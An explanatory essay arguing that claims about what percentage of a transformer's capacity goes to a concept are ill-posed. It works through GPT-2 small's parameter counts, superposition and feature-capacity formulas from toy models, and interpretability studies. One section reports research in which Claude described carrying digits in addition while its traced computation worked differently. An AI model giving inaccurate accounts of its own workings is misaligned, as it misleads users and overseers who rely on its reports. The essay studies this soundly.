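# Percentages of a transformer's capacity assigned to concepts, and why such claims are ill-posed

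## What the claim says and how a transformer spends its resources

People make claims like "30% of the model's resources go to motivation" about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chatbots sometimes produce such claims themselves when users ask how they work. The percentage may instead be assigned to French, honesty, arithmetic or anything else that people have a word for. It is hard to say what would make such a claim true, although the idea of a budget is reasonable, since a model holds a definite number of stored values and performs a definite number of arithmetic steps on each piece of text.

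If a city says it spends 30% of its budget on schools, anyone can check the figure by adding up the school payments, because the accounts list each payment under exactly one heading and the headings add up to the total. To check a claim that a transformer uses some percentage of its capacity for motivation, someone would first have to choose what to count, such as stored numbers or multiplications, and then decide which of them to list under "motivation". The claim is ill-posed, meaning that it doesn't specify a quantity until someone makes those choices.

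Some public versions of the claim give no number. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that models have to be very large because the internet text they learn from is so poor. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," Karpathy said, and guessed that a "cognitive core" might need only about a billion parameters (the stored values that training sets), against roughly a trillion in the largest models. "Most" means more than half, but it is unclear whether that refers to the parameters, the training effort or the stored information. The practical point can still be tested by building a billion-parameter model and seeing how well it reasons, but this would not measure the fraction.

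*H-Neurons* (2025) studies hallucination, the production of fluent but made-up statements. It found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, small internal units defined below, are enough to predict accurately whether a response will be a hallucination. Being enough to predict a behaviour is different from being the part of the model that the behaviour takes up, so the finding doesn't mean that 0.1% of the model is devoted to hallucinating. Understanding this difference requires knowing what the model computes.

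### One token's way through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every possible next piece of text, or token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its weights are public and its dimensions are small enough to do the arithmetic by hand. *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of width 768, 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and room for 1,024 tokens of text.

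A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a row of 768 numbers in a table, the token embedding, and adds another 768 numbers that depend only on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, describes this vector as a shared memory. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position, but by the last layer the model can predict the next token directly from it.

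Between those two points the vector passes through 12 blocks, and each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information from one position to another. The model multiplies the vector at the current position by three matrices, each 768 by 768, to get a query, a key and a value. It cuts each of these into 12 slices of 64 numbers, one slice per head. Each head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the corresponding values. A fourth matrix combines the heads' results into a vector of width 768, which the model adds to the residual stream. For example, the position of the last word in "she trained every morning because she wanted to" can receive information from the position of "trained".

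The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, the figure in Modular's *Step 01*, a tutorial on building GPT-2. It then applies a nonlinear function to each of those numbers separately and shrinks the result back to 768. Leaving out a rescaling step that comes first, the update is

h ← h + W_out · g(W_in · h + b_in) + b_out

where h is the residual stream at that position, W_in and W_out are the two matrices, b_in and b_out are lists of constants, and g is the nonlinear function.

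After the twelfth block, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which has a row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token. Software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. Each run from embedding to scores is called a forward pass.

No step in this procedure depends on the topic of the text. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and about one addition for every entry of the matrix, whatever values the vector contains, including zeros. A dense transformer, which runs each token through every block in full, therefore performs about two operations per weight per token. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its block matrices and 38.6 million in its output matrix, which together require about 247 million operations for each token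 it generates. Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values add about 37,000 operations for every token in view. With a full context of 1,024 tokens, this comes to 38 million operations, roughly 13% of the new total.

Researchers have long observed that a model's size is closely tied to the amount of arithmetic it does. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a line of work that scaled up parameters and operations per token "roughly in proportion", in a passage quoted by the blogger nostalgebraist.

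So a thousand tokens about motivation cost GPT-2 small exactly as much arithmetic as a thousand tokens about drains. The subject can still change the bill indirectly, by changing the number of tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, cuts a French sentence into more pieces than its English translation, and the French version then costs more. That is a difference in length, though, and the operations per token at a given context length stay the same. (Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward sub-networks, need separate treatment.)

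### The accounts of GPT-2 small

Some percentages of a transformer are well defined. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an interactive calculator, counts 124,439,808 parameters in GPT-2 small and divides them among the parts of the network. Anyone can check the arithmetic. In each of the twelve blocks, the attention part has four 768 × 768 matrices and 3,072 constants, for a total of 2,362,368 parameters. The feed-forward part has two 768 × 3,072 matrices and 3,840 constants, for a total of 4,722,432.

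| Part of GPT-2 small | Parameters | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| Token embeddings (which double as the output matrix) | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Attention | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| Position embeddings | 786,432 | 0.6% |
| Rescaling steps (layer norms) | 38,400 | 0.03% |

The claim "About 45% of GPT-2 small's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks" is either true or false, because the network's design divides the parameters into parts without reference to what the model has learned. Each parameter belongs to exactly one part, so the shares add up to 100%.

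The feed-forward share depends on which resource is counted. Measured by arithmetic per generated token instead of parameters, it is about 46% when the context is very short and about 40% when the context is full, because comparisons between tokens take up more of the total as the context grows. The share also depends on the model's design. GPT-2 small uses one table both to look up tokens and to score them at the end. A version with a separate output matrix would have 163 million parameters, and the feed-forward share of parameters would fall to just under 35%. These figures don't contradict each other, because each measures a different quantity or describes a different model.

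Dividing the parameters under finer headings still does not give a concept's share. The embedding table comes closest, since it has a row for every token. One row holds 768 parameters, about 0.0006% of the model, and that figure is as well-posed as the others. But a token is a string of characters, and a text can be about motivation while using words like "drive" or "ambition", explaining "why she did it", or never naming the concept at all. The row also supplies only the starting value of the residual stream, and the blocks that process it afterwards have no rows for words. *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, contrasts attention, where one can at least read off which tokens influence which, with feed-forward activations, which have no obvious semantic structure. The feed-forward blocks contain almost half of GPT-2 small's parameters.

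### Features, neurons and distributed representations

Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network's numbers do, have a unit that comes closer to a concept than any block or matrix. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and the usual picture of it is a direction with a variable strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the picture out for an activation, the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one token:

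h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each w is a direction, a vector with as many numbers as h. Each f is the strength of one property at the current token, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and is zero when the property is absent.

Evidence that a direction represents a particular concept can come from what activates it and from what happens when it is amplified. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that earlier research had found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when the bridge came up under many descriptions, in several languages and even in pictures. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, could also do this, but the strongest activations occurred only for this bridge. The earlier researchers also forced the feature to ten times its normal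 maximum. When they then asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is good evidence that the model represents the bridge and uses the representation. It is no evidence of how much of the model the bridge takes up, because a direction has no evident size to set against the size of the network. (Directions can overlap, and the overlaps do allow one exact measure of occupancy in simple models.)

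Motivation poses a further problem that the bridge mostly doesn't. It is a human category, named before anyone looks inside the model. A model might well have separate features for the word "motivation", characters who want something, the reasons behind a crime, management talk about staff morale, and questions that begin with "why". Measuring the network can't settle which of these belong to motivation, because that depends on what the person making the claim meant by the word.

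Neurons seem like better units to count. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside a feed-forward block, one of the 3,072 numbers in the middle of the update above. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, so the fraction in *H-Neurons* would be at most 36 neurons in a model of that size. If every neuron dealt with a single concept, we could find a concept's share by sorting the neurons by concept and counting them.

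Neural networks tend to use distributed representations, in which each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Suppose two units represent "French" with the direction (1, 1) and "question" with the direction (1, −1). A token that is French with strength 3 and part of a question with strength 1 then gives the activation (4, 2). French contributes 3 to the second unit's value of 2 and the question contributes −1, so their shares would have to be 150% and −50%.

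Shi and colleagues use a similar pair of directions to distinguish what a network represents from how its individual units look. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each feature on its own unit. The directions stay at right angles and no information is lost, but the number of units that respond to French drops from two to one. The choice of axes is less arbitrary for real neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so gives those axes a role in the computation. There is much less reason to prefer one set of axes to another in the residual stream.

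### Five conditions for a share

The accounts of GPT-2 small show what a percentage needs in order to say how much of a model something takes up. For the share of a concept, the requirements come to these five:

1. The claim names a resource, such as parameters, operations or neurons.
2. It comes with a rule that decides what belongs to the concept.
3. The rule divides the resource without counting anything twice, so that the shares of all concepts, together with whatever serves none of them, add up to 100%.
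4. The result does not move with arbitrary choices of description, such as the choice of axes or how finely a researcher splits up "motivation".
5. The claim states its input distribution, the collection of texts over which the measurement is averaged, wherever the quantity depends on the text.

The words "resources" and "capacity" do not meet the requirement to name a specific resource. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities involved in discussions of neural network capacity, including the ratio of features to dimensions, the number of messages a vector can distinguish at a given precision, and the width a network needs to compute a given family of functions. They warn that comparisons make sense only between counts of the same resource. Somebody who assigns 30% of a model's capacity to motivation has not yet said which of the seven quantities they mean.

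The ban on double counting doesn't apply to percentages that describe how widespread something is. In a bilingual town, 80% of the people may speak English and 50% French, which adds up to more than 100% because some people speak both. "30% of the neurons respond to texts about motivation" could be a claim of this type, given a threshold for responding. But the phrase "go to motivation" describes an allocation, and a listener will infer that 70% is left for other things. That inference doesn't hold when the figures can overlap, since the same neurons might also respond to French, to questions and to many other properties.

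The need for an input distribution is easy to overlook because parameters don't require one. GPT-2 small has 45.5% of its parameters in feed-forward blocks regardless of its input. Activations exist only while the model processes text, so their average depends on the text. An average over job applications will contain more signs of motivation than one over tax tables, and neither collection is a more correct choice of input distribution.

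*H-Neurons* gives its share a clear resource, neurons, and a clear rule, which is to count a neuron if it helps predict hallucination. But it selects them with a statistical fit that penalizes the number and size of its coefficients. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, such a fit tends to keep one and drop the rest, so the share can leave out neurons that also help predict hallucination.

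*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested the method on several models and datasets and found that the selected neurons still predicted hallucination. Suppressing them also changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did, so the set has some causal influence. But the method selected representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets. The small percentage therefore reflects how few neurons are enough for prediction. The number involved in hallucination could be far larger, and the selected set changes with the texts.

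### Ill-posed, false and unknown

Attention holds 22.8% of GPT-2 small's parameters, so the claim that it holds 60% is false. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same claim is true of a commercial model whose design is secret, but an engineer at the company could settle it by counting. Counting could not settle a claim about the share of a model's capacity assigned to motivation, because even an engineer with every weight, every activation and unlimited time would not know what to count.

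Suppose a field measures 20 metres by 30 metres, so its area is 600 square metres. There is no correct percentage of the area to credit to the shorter side, even with better measurements, because the area is the product of both sides. One could still invent a rule. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so one might divide the logarithm of 20 by the logarithm of 600 and credit the shorter side with 47%. But if the same field is measured in kilometres, the rule gives 53%, so the percentage depends on the choice of unit.

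Calling a claim ill-posed rather than false leaves open that someone may supply the missing choices and arrive at a definite, even useful, quantity. Until then, neither 30% nor 3% is closer to the truth.

People sometimes speak of a *fixed* 30%, which implies that the share is the same for every prompt. A finished model's parameters stay constant while it runs, but its activations change with every token, so a constant share of activity would be a strong empirical claim that needs its own evidence. "Fixed" also suggests that the capacity is reserved, like a section of a hard disk that other files cannot use. The architecture of a dense transformer does not reserve capacity this way, because the same matrices process every token. Training could in principle produce neurons that serve only motivation, but an investigator would have to find them and show that they are inactive on everything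 else.

### Why a model's own figure is not a measurement

A chatbot can misdescribe its own computation, so a percentage it offers about itself is not necessarily more reliable than an outside investigator's estimate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used several parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and another worked like a lookup table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one the trace showed. The researchers suggest that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text but learns to add through a separate process, so the two need not match.

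A transformer would have more difficulty reporting a percentage of its capacity than its method of addition. When it adds 36 and 59, the sum at least takes shape in the activations of the forward pass that produces the answer. A share of the parameters doesn't take shape there, because the forward pass multiplies vectors by the weights but never takes the weights as input and counts them. A share of activity averaged over many texts would require figures from forward passes unrelated to the current conversation.

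Self-reports can still have some value. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from October 2025, tested them by injecting the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asking what the model noticed. The models sometimes detected that a concept was present and named it correctly. The experimenters could check the answers because they had chosen the concept themselves. They could not check a reported share of motivation without first defining what such a share is.

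The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds, for every token in the vocabulary, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more disposed to output that token now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. The paper calls the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions the J-space. The researchers split Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal vectors for a range of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance (roughly, its squared length).

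They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. While the model worked on its answer, they swapped one item's representation for another's. Swapping along the J-space part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of the same strength along the remainder.

A model's verbal reports about a concept seem to depend mostly on a small part of its representation of that concept. Other experiments in the paper also suggest this. Claude could break lines of text at the right column while no character count appeared in the J-space, and the count appeared there once a question required it. If verbal reports draw on so little of the internal activity, they are a poor way to estimate how much of that activity concerns motivation, even after someone has defined that quantity.

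Someone could turn the 6–7% figure into another ill-posed claim, such as that Claude is aware of 6% of its thoughts. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes a "small collection" of internal patterns, which may lead readers to put a number on it. But the percentage has no definite meaning without the paper's qualifications. The paper specifies a resource (variance), a rule (the best-fitting combination of 16 token directions), and the set of concepts and layers measured. It also notes that there are more token directions than dimensions, so the same activation can be split up in many ways, and that the limit on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary.

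A chatbot can be right about a percentage. Asked about GPT-2 small, it may well answer that the feed-forward blocks hold about 45% of the parameters. It can get this figure by recalling the model's published dimensions and doing simple arithmetic, and anyone can check the result. There is no comparable record to recall for motivation, but the chatbot can produce a figure for it just as fluently.

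## How features share dimensions, and the exact measure of a feature's share

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a fraction of a dimension is a natural unit for how much room a feature takes up. In toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data, every feature has an exact fraction of this kind. This fraction is probably the strongest candidate for a real share of capacity that interpretability research has produced, but it is hard to apply to a full-sized transformer.

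### Two features in one dimension

If an activation is a sum of scaled feature directions, a space with m dimensions has room for only m features whose directions are all at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more than m features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

The cost of overlap is interference. A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of the activation h with the direction w_i, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives

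w_i · h = |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

where |w_i| is the length of the direction and f_i is the strength of the feature. The first term is the signal. Every other active feature adds an error, which is larger the more its direction overlaps with w_i.

Shi and colleagues work out in full the smallest example, in which a single number represents two features. Suppose the features are "in French" and "contains computer code", each either 0 or 1, and the network gives French the direction +1 and code the direction −1. The activation is then h = f₁ − f₂. A French text produces 1, a text with code produces −1, and a text with neither produces 0.

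A later layer can separate these cases with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU(h) gives the value for French and ReLU(−h) gives the value for code, and both are right in all three cases. They are wrong only when a text is in French and also contains code, because h is then 0 and both features seem to be absent.

If French and code each occur independently in 1% of texts, they occur together in one text in 10,000, and sharing a dimension produces an error only in those texts. Giving the dimension to French and ignoring code produces an error in one text in 100. If each feature occurs with probability p, the total expected squared error is 2p² for sharing and p for ignoring one feature, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

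The ReLU is essential to this. At p = 1%, the ReLU readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, captures half, however rare the features are.

Three features can share a plane in a similar way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active alone with strength t, the activation's dot product is t with that feature's direction and −t/2 with each of the other two, and the ReLU removes the negative values. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from one where none of them is active. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In larger arrangements some of the interference is positive, and a network can remove small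 amounts of it by subtracting a constant before the ReLU, although this also weakens the real signals.

### A fraction of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The numerator is feature i's squared overlap with itself, and the denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, a whole dimension. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a direction of length zero, and its capacity is set to 0. French and code, on opposite sides of one dimension, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

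Elhage and colleagues had already introduced the same quantity, which they called feature dimensionality. Their formula divides |w_i|² by the sum of (ŵ_i · w_j)², where ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length one. Multiplying the top and bottom by |w_i|² gives the formula above.

If the feature strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, a feature's capacity C_i is also the squared correlation between its true strength and its dot-product reading. A capacity of 2/5 then means that the reading, before any ReLU, accounts for 40% of the variance in the feature's strength.

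The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, so they can work as shares. The proof starts with the list of feature i's overlaps with all N features, rescaled to length one so that C_i is the square of the i-th entry. The N rescaled lists are vectors in N dimensions, but they lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions because the features are directions in m dimensions. The i-th entry of a unit vector in that subspace can't exceed the length of the projection onto the subspace of the unit vector along the i-th axis. The squared lengths of all N projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

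Now take five features in two dimensions, with directions of length one arranged as a regular pentagon. Each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° ≈ 0.309 and with the two directions further away by cos 144° ≈ −0.809. The squares of these numbers are about 0.095 and 0.655, so

C = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1 / 2.5 = 2/5

Each of the five features has a capacity of two fifths of a dimension. These capacities add up to 2, so the features use up the whole plane, and each has 20% of it.

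This is a real percentage because it divides a specific resource, the dimensions of one layer, by a fixed rule, and the shares add up to 100% without counting anything twice. Rotating the axes or lengthening all the directions by the same factor leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on a choice of test inputs, because the formula uses only the weights. In the pentagon, "This feature has 30% of the layer" would be false, just as it is false that attention holds 60% of GPT-2 small's parameters.

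### How toy models divide their dimensions

Training produces the pentagon in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The model's input is a list of feature strengths, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, expands it again with the transpose of W, adds constants and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and the constants to reproduce the input as accurately as possible, counting errors more heavily on any features the researchers have marked as more important.

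When features were active all the time, the network gave whole dimensions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, it represented more of them in superposition. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed the regular pentagon. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a solid with eight corners. The researchers thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model.

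A feature's share can change even when the feature doesn't. When the team made one of the five pentagon features more frequent in the data, the other directions moved away from it, which left it more room. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Each of the four remaining features then had half a dimension, or 25% of the plane instead of 20%, although they were as frequent in the data as before.

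Scherlis and colleagues explain such divisions as the best way to allocate a limited total capacity, which training moves to wherever it reduces the error most. At the optimum, a little extra capacity must bring the same benefit for every feature that shares dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the total error. A feature gets a whole dimension if the benefit is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1, and the network drops a feature if the benefit is below that level even at zero capacity.

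Their own toy model makes this precise. It has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ v_i x_i², where x_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its importance, using fewer neurons than there are features. The best division depends on the kurtosis of the feature strengths. This is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square (for strengths centred on zero), and it is high when a quantity is usually zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. At or below 3, features never share: the most important ones get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. Above 3, features in a middle range of importance get

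C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

where k is the kurtosis and λ is a threshold, set so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Features with v_i above λ get a whole dimension, and the network drops those with v_i below 2λ/(k − 1).

Suppose six features compete for three dimensions. Each is active 10% of the time, with a strength spread evenly around zero, which gives a kurtosis of 18. Five of them have importance 1. The formula gives the sixth feature these shares:

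| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Its share of the three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 24.8% |
| 2.125 or more | 1 | 33.3% |

In this model, a percentage such as 24.8% is well defined and is explained by how much the feature matters to the task and how often it occurs. A claim about motivation's share of a chatbot's capacity would be legitimate if someone could define and explain that share in the same way.

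How features divide a network's dimensions depends on the network's task and design as well as on the features. With six features and three dimensions, the model of Elhage and colleagues can keep a feature in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other, while the sum-of-squares model gives such a feature its own dimension. Both results are exact, but a feature has no share independent of the network.

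### Describing the same activations differently

In a toy model, the researchers define the features before training. Two small calculations show how much the percentages depend on that definition.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, motivation along (1, 0) and French along (0, 1). The directions are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1 and a share of 50%. Someone else thinks that motivation is really two features, wanting money and wanting praise, and gives them directions of length one at 30 degrees to either side of the original. Any activation along (1, 0) is still expressible, as equal amounts of the two new features. Each new direction overlaps with the other by cos 60° = 1/2 and with French by 1/2 or −1/2, so all three capacities are

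1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

Motivation now has 4/3 dimensions out of two, or 67%, and French has fallen from 50% to 33%. The network hasn't changed, but motivation's share rose because the second person drew a finer distinction within it.

The other calculation changes only the units. Two directions of length one at 45 degrees to each other have a squared overlap of 1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If we measure the second feature's strength on a scale where every value is half as large, and double the length of its direction to compensate, strength times direction stays the same, and so does every activation. But the squared overlap rises from 1/2 to 2, so the first feature's capacity falls by half, to 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

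In toy models, the experimental setup fixes the units. Elhage and colleagues draw the strengths of active features from the range 0 to 1, and Scherlis and colleagues give every feature a variance of one. An investigator could apply the second rule to a trained model by rescaling each feature to have a variance of one over some collection of texts. The shares would then depend on the choice of texts, which is acceptable as long as the investigator specifies them.

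There is also a way to avoid the problem of units. The capacity formula assumes that a later layer reads a feature along its own direction, but a real network doesn't have to do this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the direction used to read one feature needs to be nearly at right angles to the directions that represent the others. In the 45-degree example, the features' directions are (1, 0) and roughly (0.71, 0.71). Reading with (1, −1) gives exactly the first feature's strength, and reading with (0, 1.41) gives exactly the second's. Neither feature interferes with the other, so it seems odd to say that each has only two thirds of a dimension.

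Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition in an appendix that fits this intuition. A feature's capacity is the squared length of its direction after the space has been stretched so that the feature directions spread evenly over it. Any two directions in a plane that don't lie on the same line get a capacity of 1 each, whatever their lengths. The capacities always add up to the number of dimensions the directions span. The team left open which definition would be more useful in realistic models.

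The alternative measure still depends on units once there are more features than dimensions. Three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each have a capacity of 2/3. Doubling the length of one raises its capacity to 8/9 and lowers the others to 5/9. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) removes this dependence by first rescaling every direction to length one. Rescaling alone would make a barely represented feature count as much as a strongly represented one, so the paper sets the value to zero for features that the network doesn't represent, which requires choosing a cutoff.

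This last version handles the problem of units well. But splitting motivation into two features still raises its share from 50% to 67%, because all the directions in that example already had length one.

A defender of shares could reply that only one of the two descriptions is correct. If texts about wanting money push the activation 30 degrees to one side, the original description represents this as a mixture of motivation and French, while the finer description needs only one active feature. If the activation only moves along (1, 0), the finer description is needlessly complicated, because its two features always occur together. On this view, the correct list of features for a trained network is the one that explains its activations most simply, and motivation's share is unknown rather than ill-posed.

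That is a serious reply, and toy models show that such a list can exist. But it requires a precise standard of economy, and the percentage is only as definite as the standard. Elhage and colleagues found it difficult to define a feature at all. They considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, on which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a neuron of its own. That definition refers to a different and larger network from the one under study. (Sparse autoencoders try to estimate an economical list from activations, and need a discussion of their own.)

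### What a trained transformer doesn't supply

Computing capacities for GPT-2 small would require a complete list of its features, with a direction and a unit for each. The list has to be complete because every missing feature leaves a term out of the denominator, which makes the remaining capacities look too large. In the pentagon, an investigator who had found only two neighbouring features would calculate a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.095) ≈ 0.91 for each instead of the correct 0.40, and nothing in the calculation would show that three features were missing.

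The team behind the capacity paper acknowledged this limit in an online discussion, saying they had no general technique for defining capacity across different architectures and loss functions (measures of the error that training reduces). They thought the method could in principle work layer by layer if the features were known, but said that in complicated settings it is much less clear what the "right" or "natural" features are. Elhage and colleagues were similarly cautious, writing that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

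The closest thing a language model has to a ready-made list of features is its vocabulary, because the rows of the output matrix give each token's direction exactly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats tokens as features and examines four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly one divided by the model's width, as the paper's theory predicts when many features all share the space. This is reasonable evidence that superposition occurs at the output of real language models.

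GPT-2 small has 50,257 token directions in 768 dimensions, so the average capacity of a token is at most 768/50,257, or about 0.015 of a dimension, which is 0.002% of the output space. One could also compute the exact capacity of a single token, such as "motivation", but a token is not a concept, and the result would apply only to the last step of the model.

Even with a complete list of features, the capacity formula would only give a feature's share of a single layer. If motivation had 2% of the dimensions after the sixth block and none after the first, a claim about the whole model would need a rule for combining the layers. Averaging over layers is one option, but it would treat a feature that stays unchanged in the residual stream as taking up new space after each block.

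The assumption of one direction per feature may also fail for some concepts. Shi and colleagues describe research that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles within planes. Changing a model's activations within those planes changed its answers to some questions about dates. Researchers disagree about whether these circles are made up of simpler, overlapping features. Depending on the answer, the days of the week might count as one, two or seven features, and each count would give a different list of features and different shares.

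Finally, capacity measures how much room a feature has, not how much the network uses it. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the two coincide because the network's only task is to reproduce its features. A language model's task is to predict text, so it could give a feature plenty of room in one layer even if later layers make little use of it, or it could rely heavily on a feature with very little room.

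### Seven meanings of "capacity"

People who say "30% of the model's capacity" rarely have the formula of Scherlis and colleagues in mind. Feature capacity is only one of the seven quantities that Shi and colleagues distinguish:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ratio of features to dimensions | How many directions there are for each dimension |
| Feature capacity | How the dimensions of a layer divide among the listed features |
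| Welch bound | How small the largest overlap between directions of length one can be |
| Linear-access width | How wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature |
| Sparse-recovery width | How wide it must be for a search for the sparsest explanation to recover every feature |
| Information capacity | How many different states a layer can distinguish at a given precision |
| Computational capacity | How many functions of the features a network of a given width can compute |

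Of the seven measures, only feature capacity assigns shares to individual features. The other six describe a layer or a network as a whole, and a concept could have 30% of one of these only if someone added a rule for dividing it. Three of them show how much the results would differ.

Suppose that at most k features are active at once and that a fixed linear readout must recover each one with an error below ε. Interference from the active features can add up, so the overlap between any two features' directions has to be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping every pair below that limit requires d to be around k²/ε² times the logarithm of the total number of features. Garg and colleagues proved that, with a linear readout, d has to grow almost with the square of k however the directions are arranged. With a nonlinear method that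 searches for the sparsest explanation, d needs to grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithm.

The total number of features appears only inside the logarithm in both cases, so a layer can store exponentially many features as long as few of them are active together. Adding one more rare feature needs almost no extra width, but doubling the number of features active at once needs about four times the width under a linear readout. The width needed therefore depends mostly on simultaneous activity. How much of that activity relates to motivation depends on the text, which makes the idea of a fixed share awkward.

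If every coordinate of an activation lies between −R and R, and values are distinguishable only if they differ by at least δ, a layer of width m has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states. With 256 distinguishable values (8 bits) per coordinate, the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small could hold 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits at each position. Rearranging the feature directions doesn't change this number.

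A yes-or-no feature can carry at most one bit, which is 0.016% of the total. If it is present in 1% of texts, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, or 0.0013%. The same feature might have a dimension to itself, which would be 0.13% of the 768 dimensions. The largest of these percentages is a hundred times the smallest.

**Functions that a network can compute.** Storing features is easier than calculating new ones from them. Consider features such as "in French and a question", which are present only when two others are. Shi and colleagues describe a result by the researchers Adler and Shavit, who compared the width needed to store many such combinations with the width needed to compute them. Storage can be exponential in the width. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any ordered selection of these combinations is limited to a number that grows at most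 like the square of the width, divided by its logarithm. Doubling the width of a layer therefore roughly squares the number of features it can store, but no more than about quadruples the number of combinations it can compute. (The limit applies to networks that must handle every selection in a large family. A network built for one particular selection may need less.)

By this measure, a concept could take up much of a model's storage but little of its computation. A model might represent dozens of kinds of motive and compute little from them. It might also represent only one kind and combine it with almost everything else.

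### How many features fit in a given width

If a layer had room for a known number of features, that number could serve as the denominator of a percentage. Research from 2026 has made the theory more precise, and it suggests that the layer's width alone does not determine this number.

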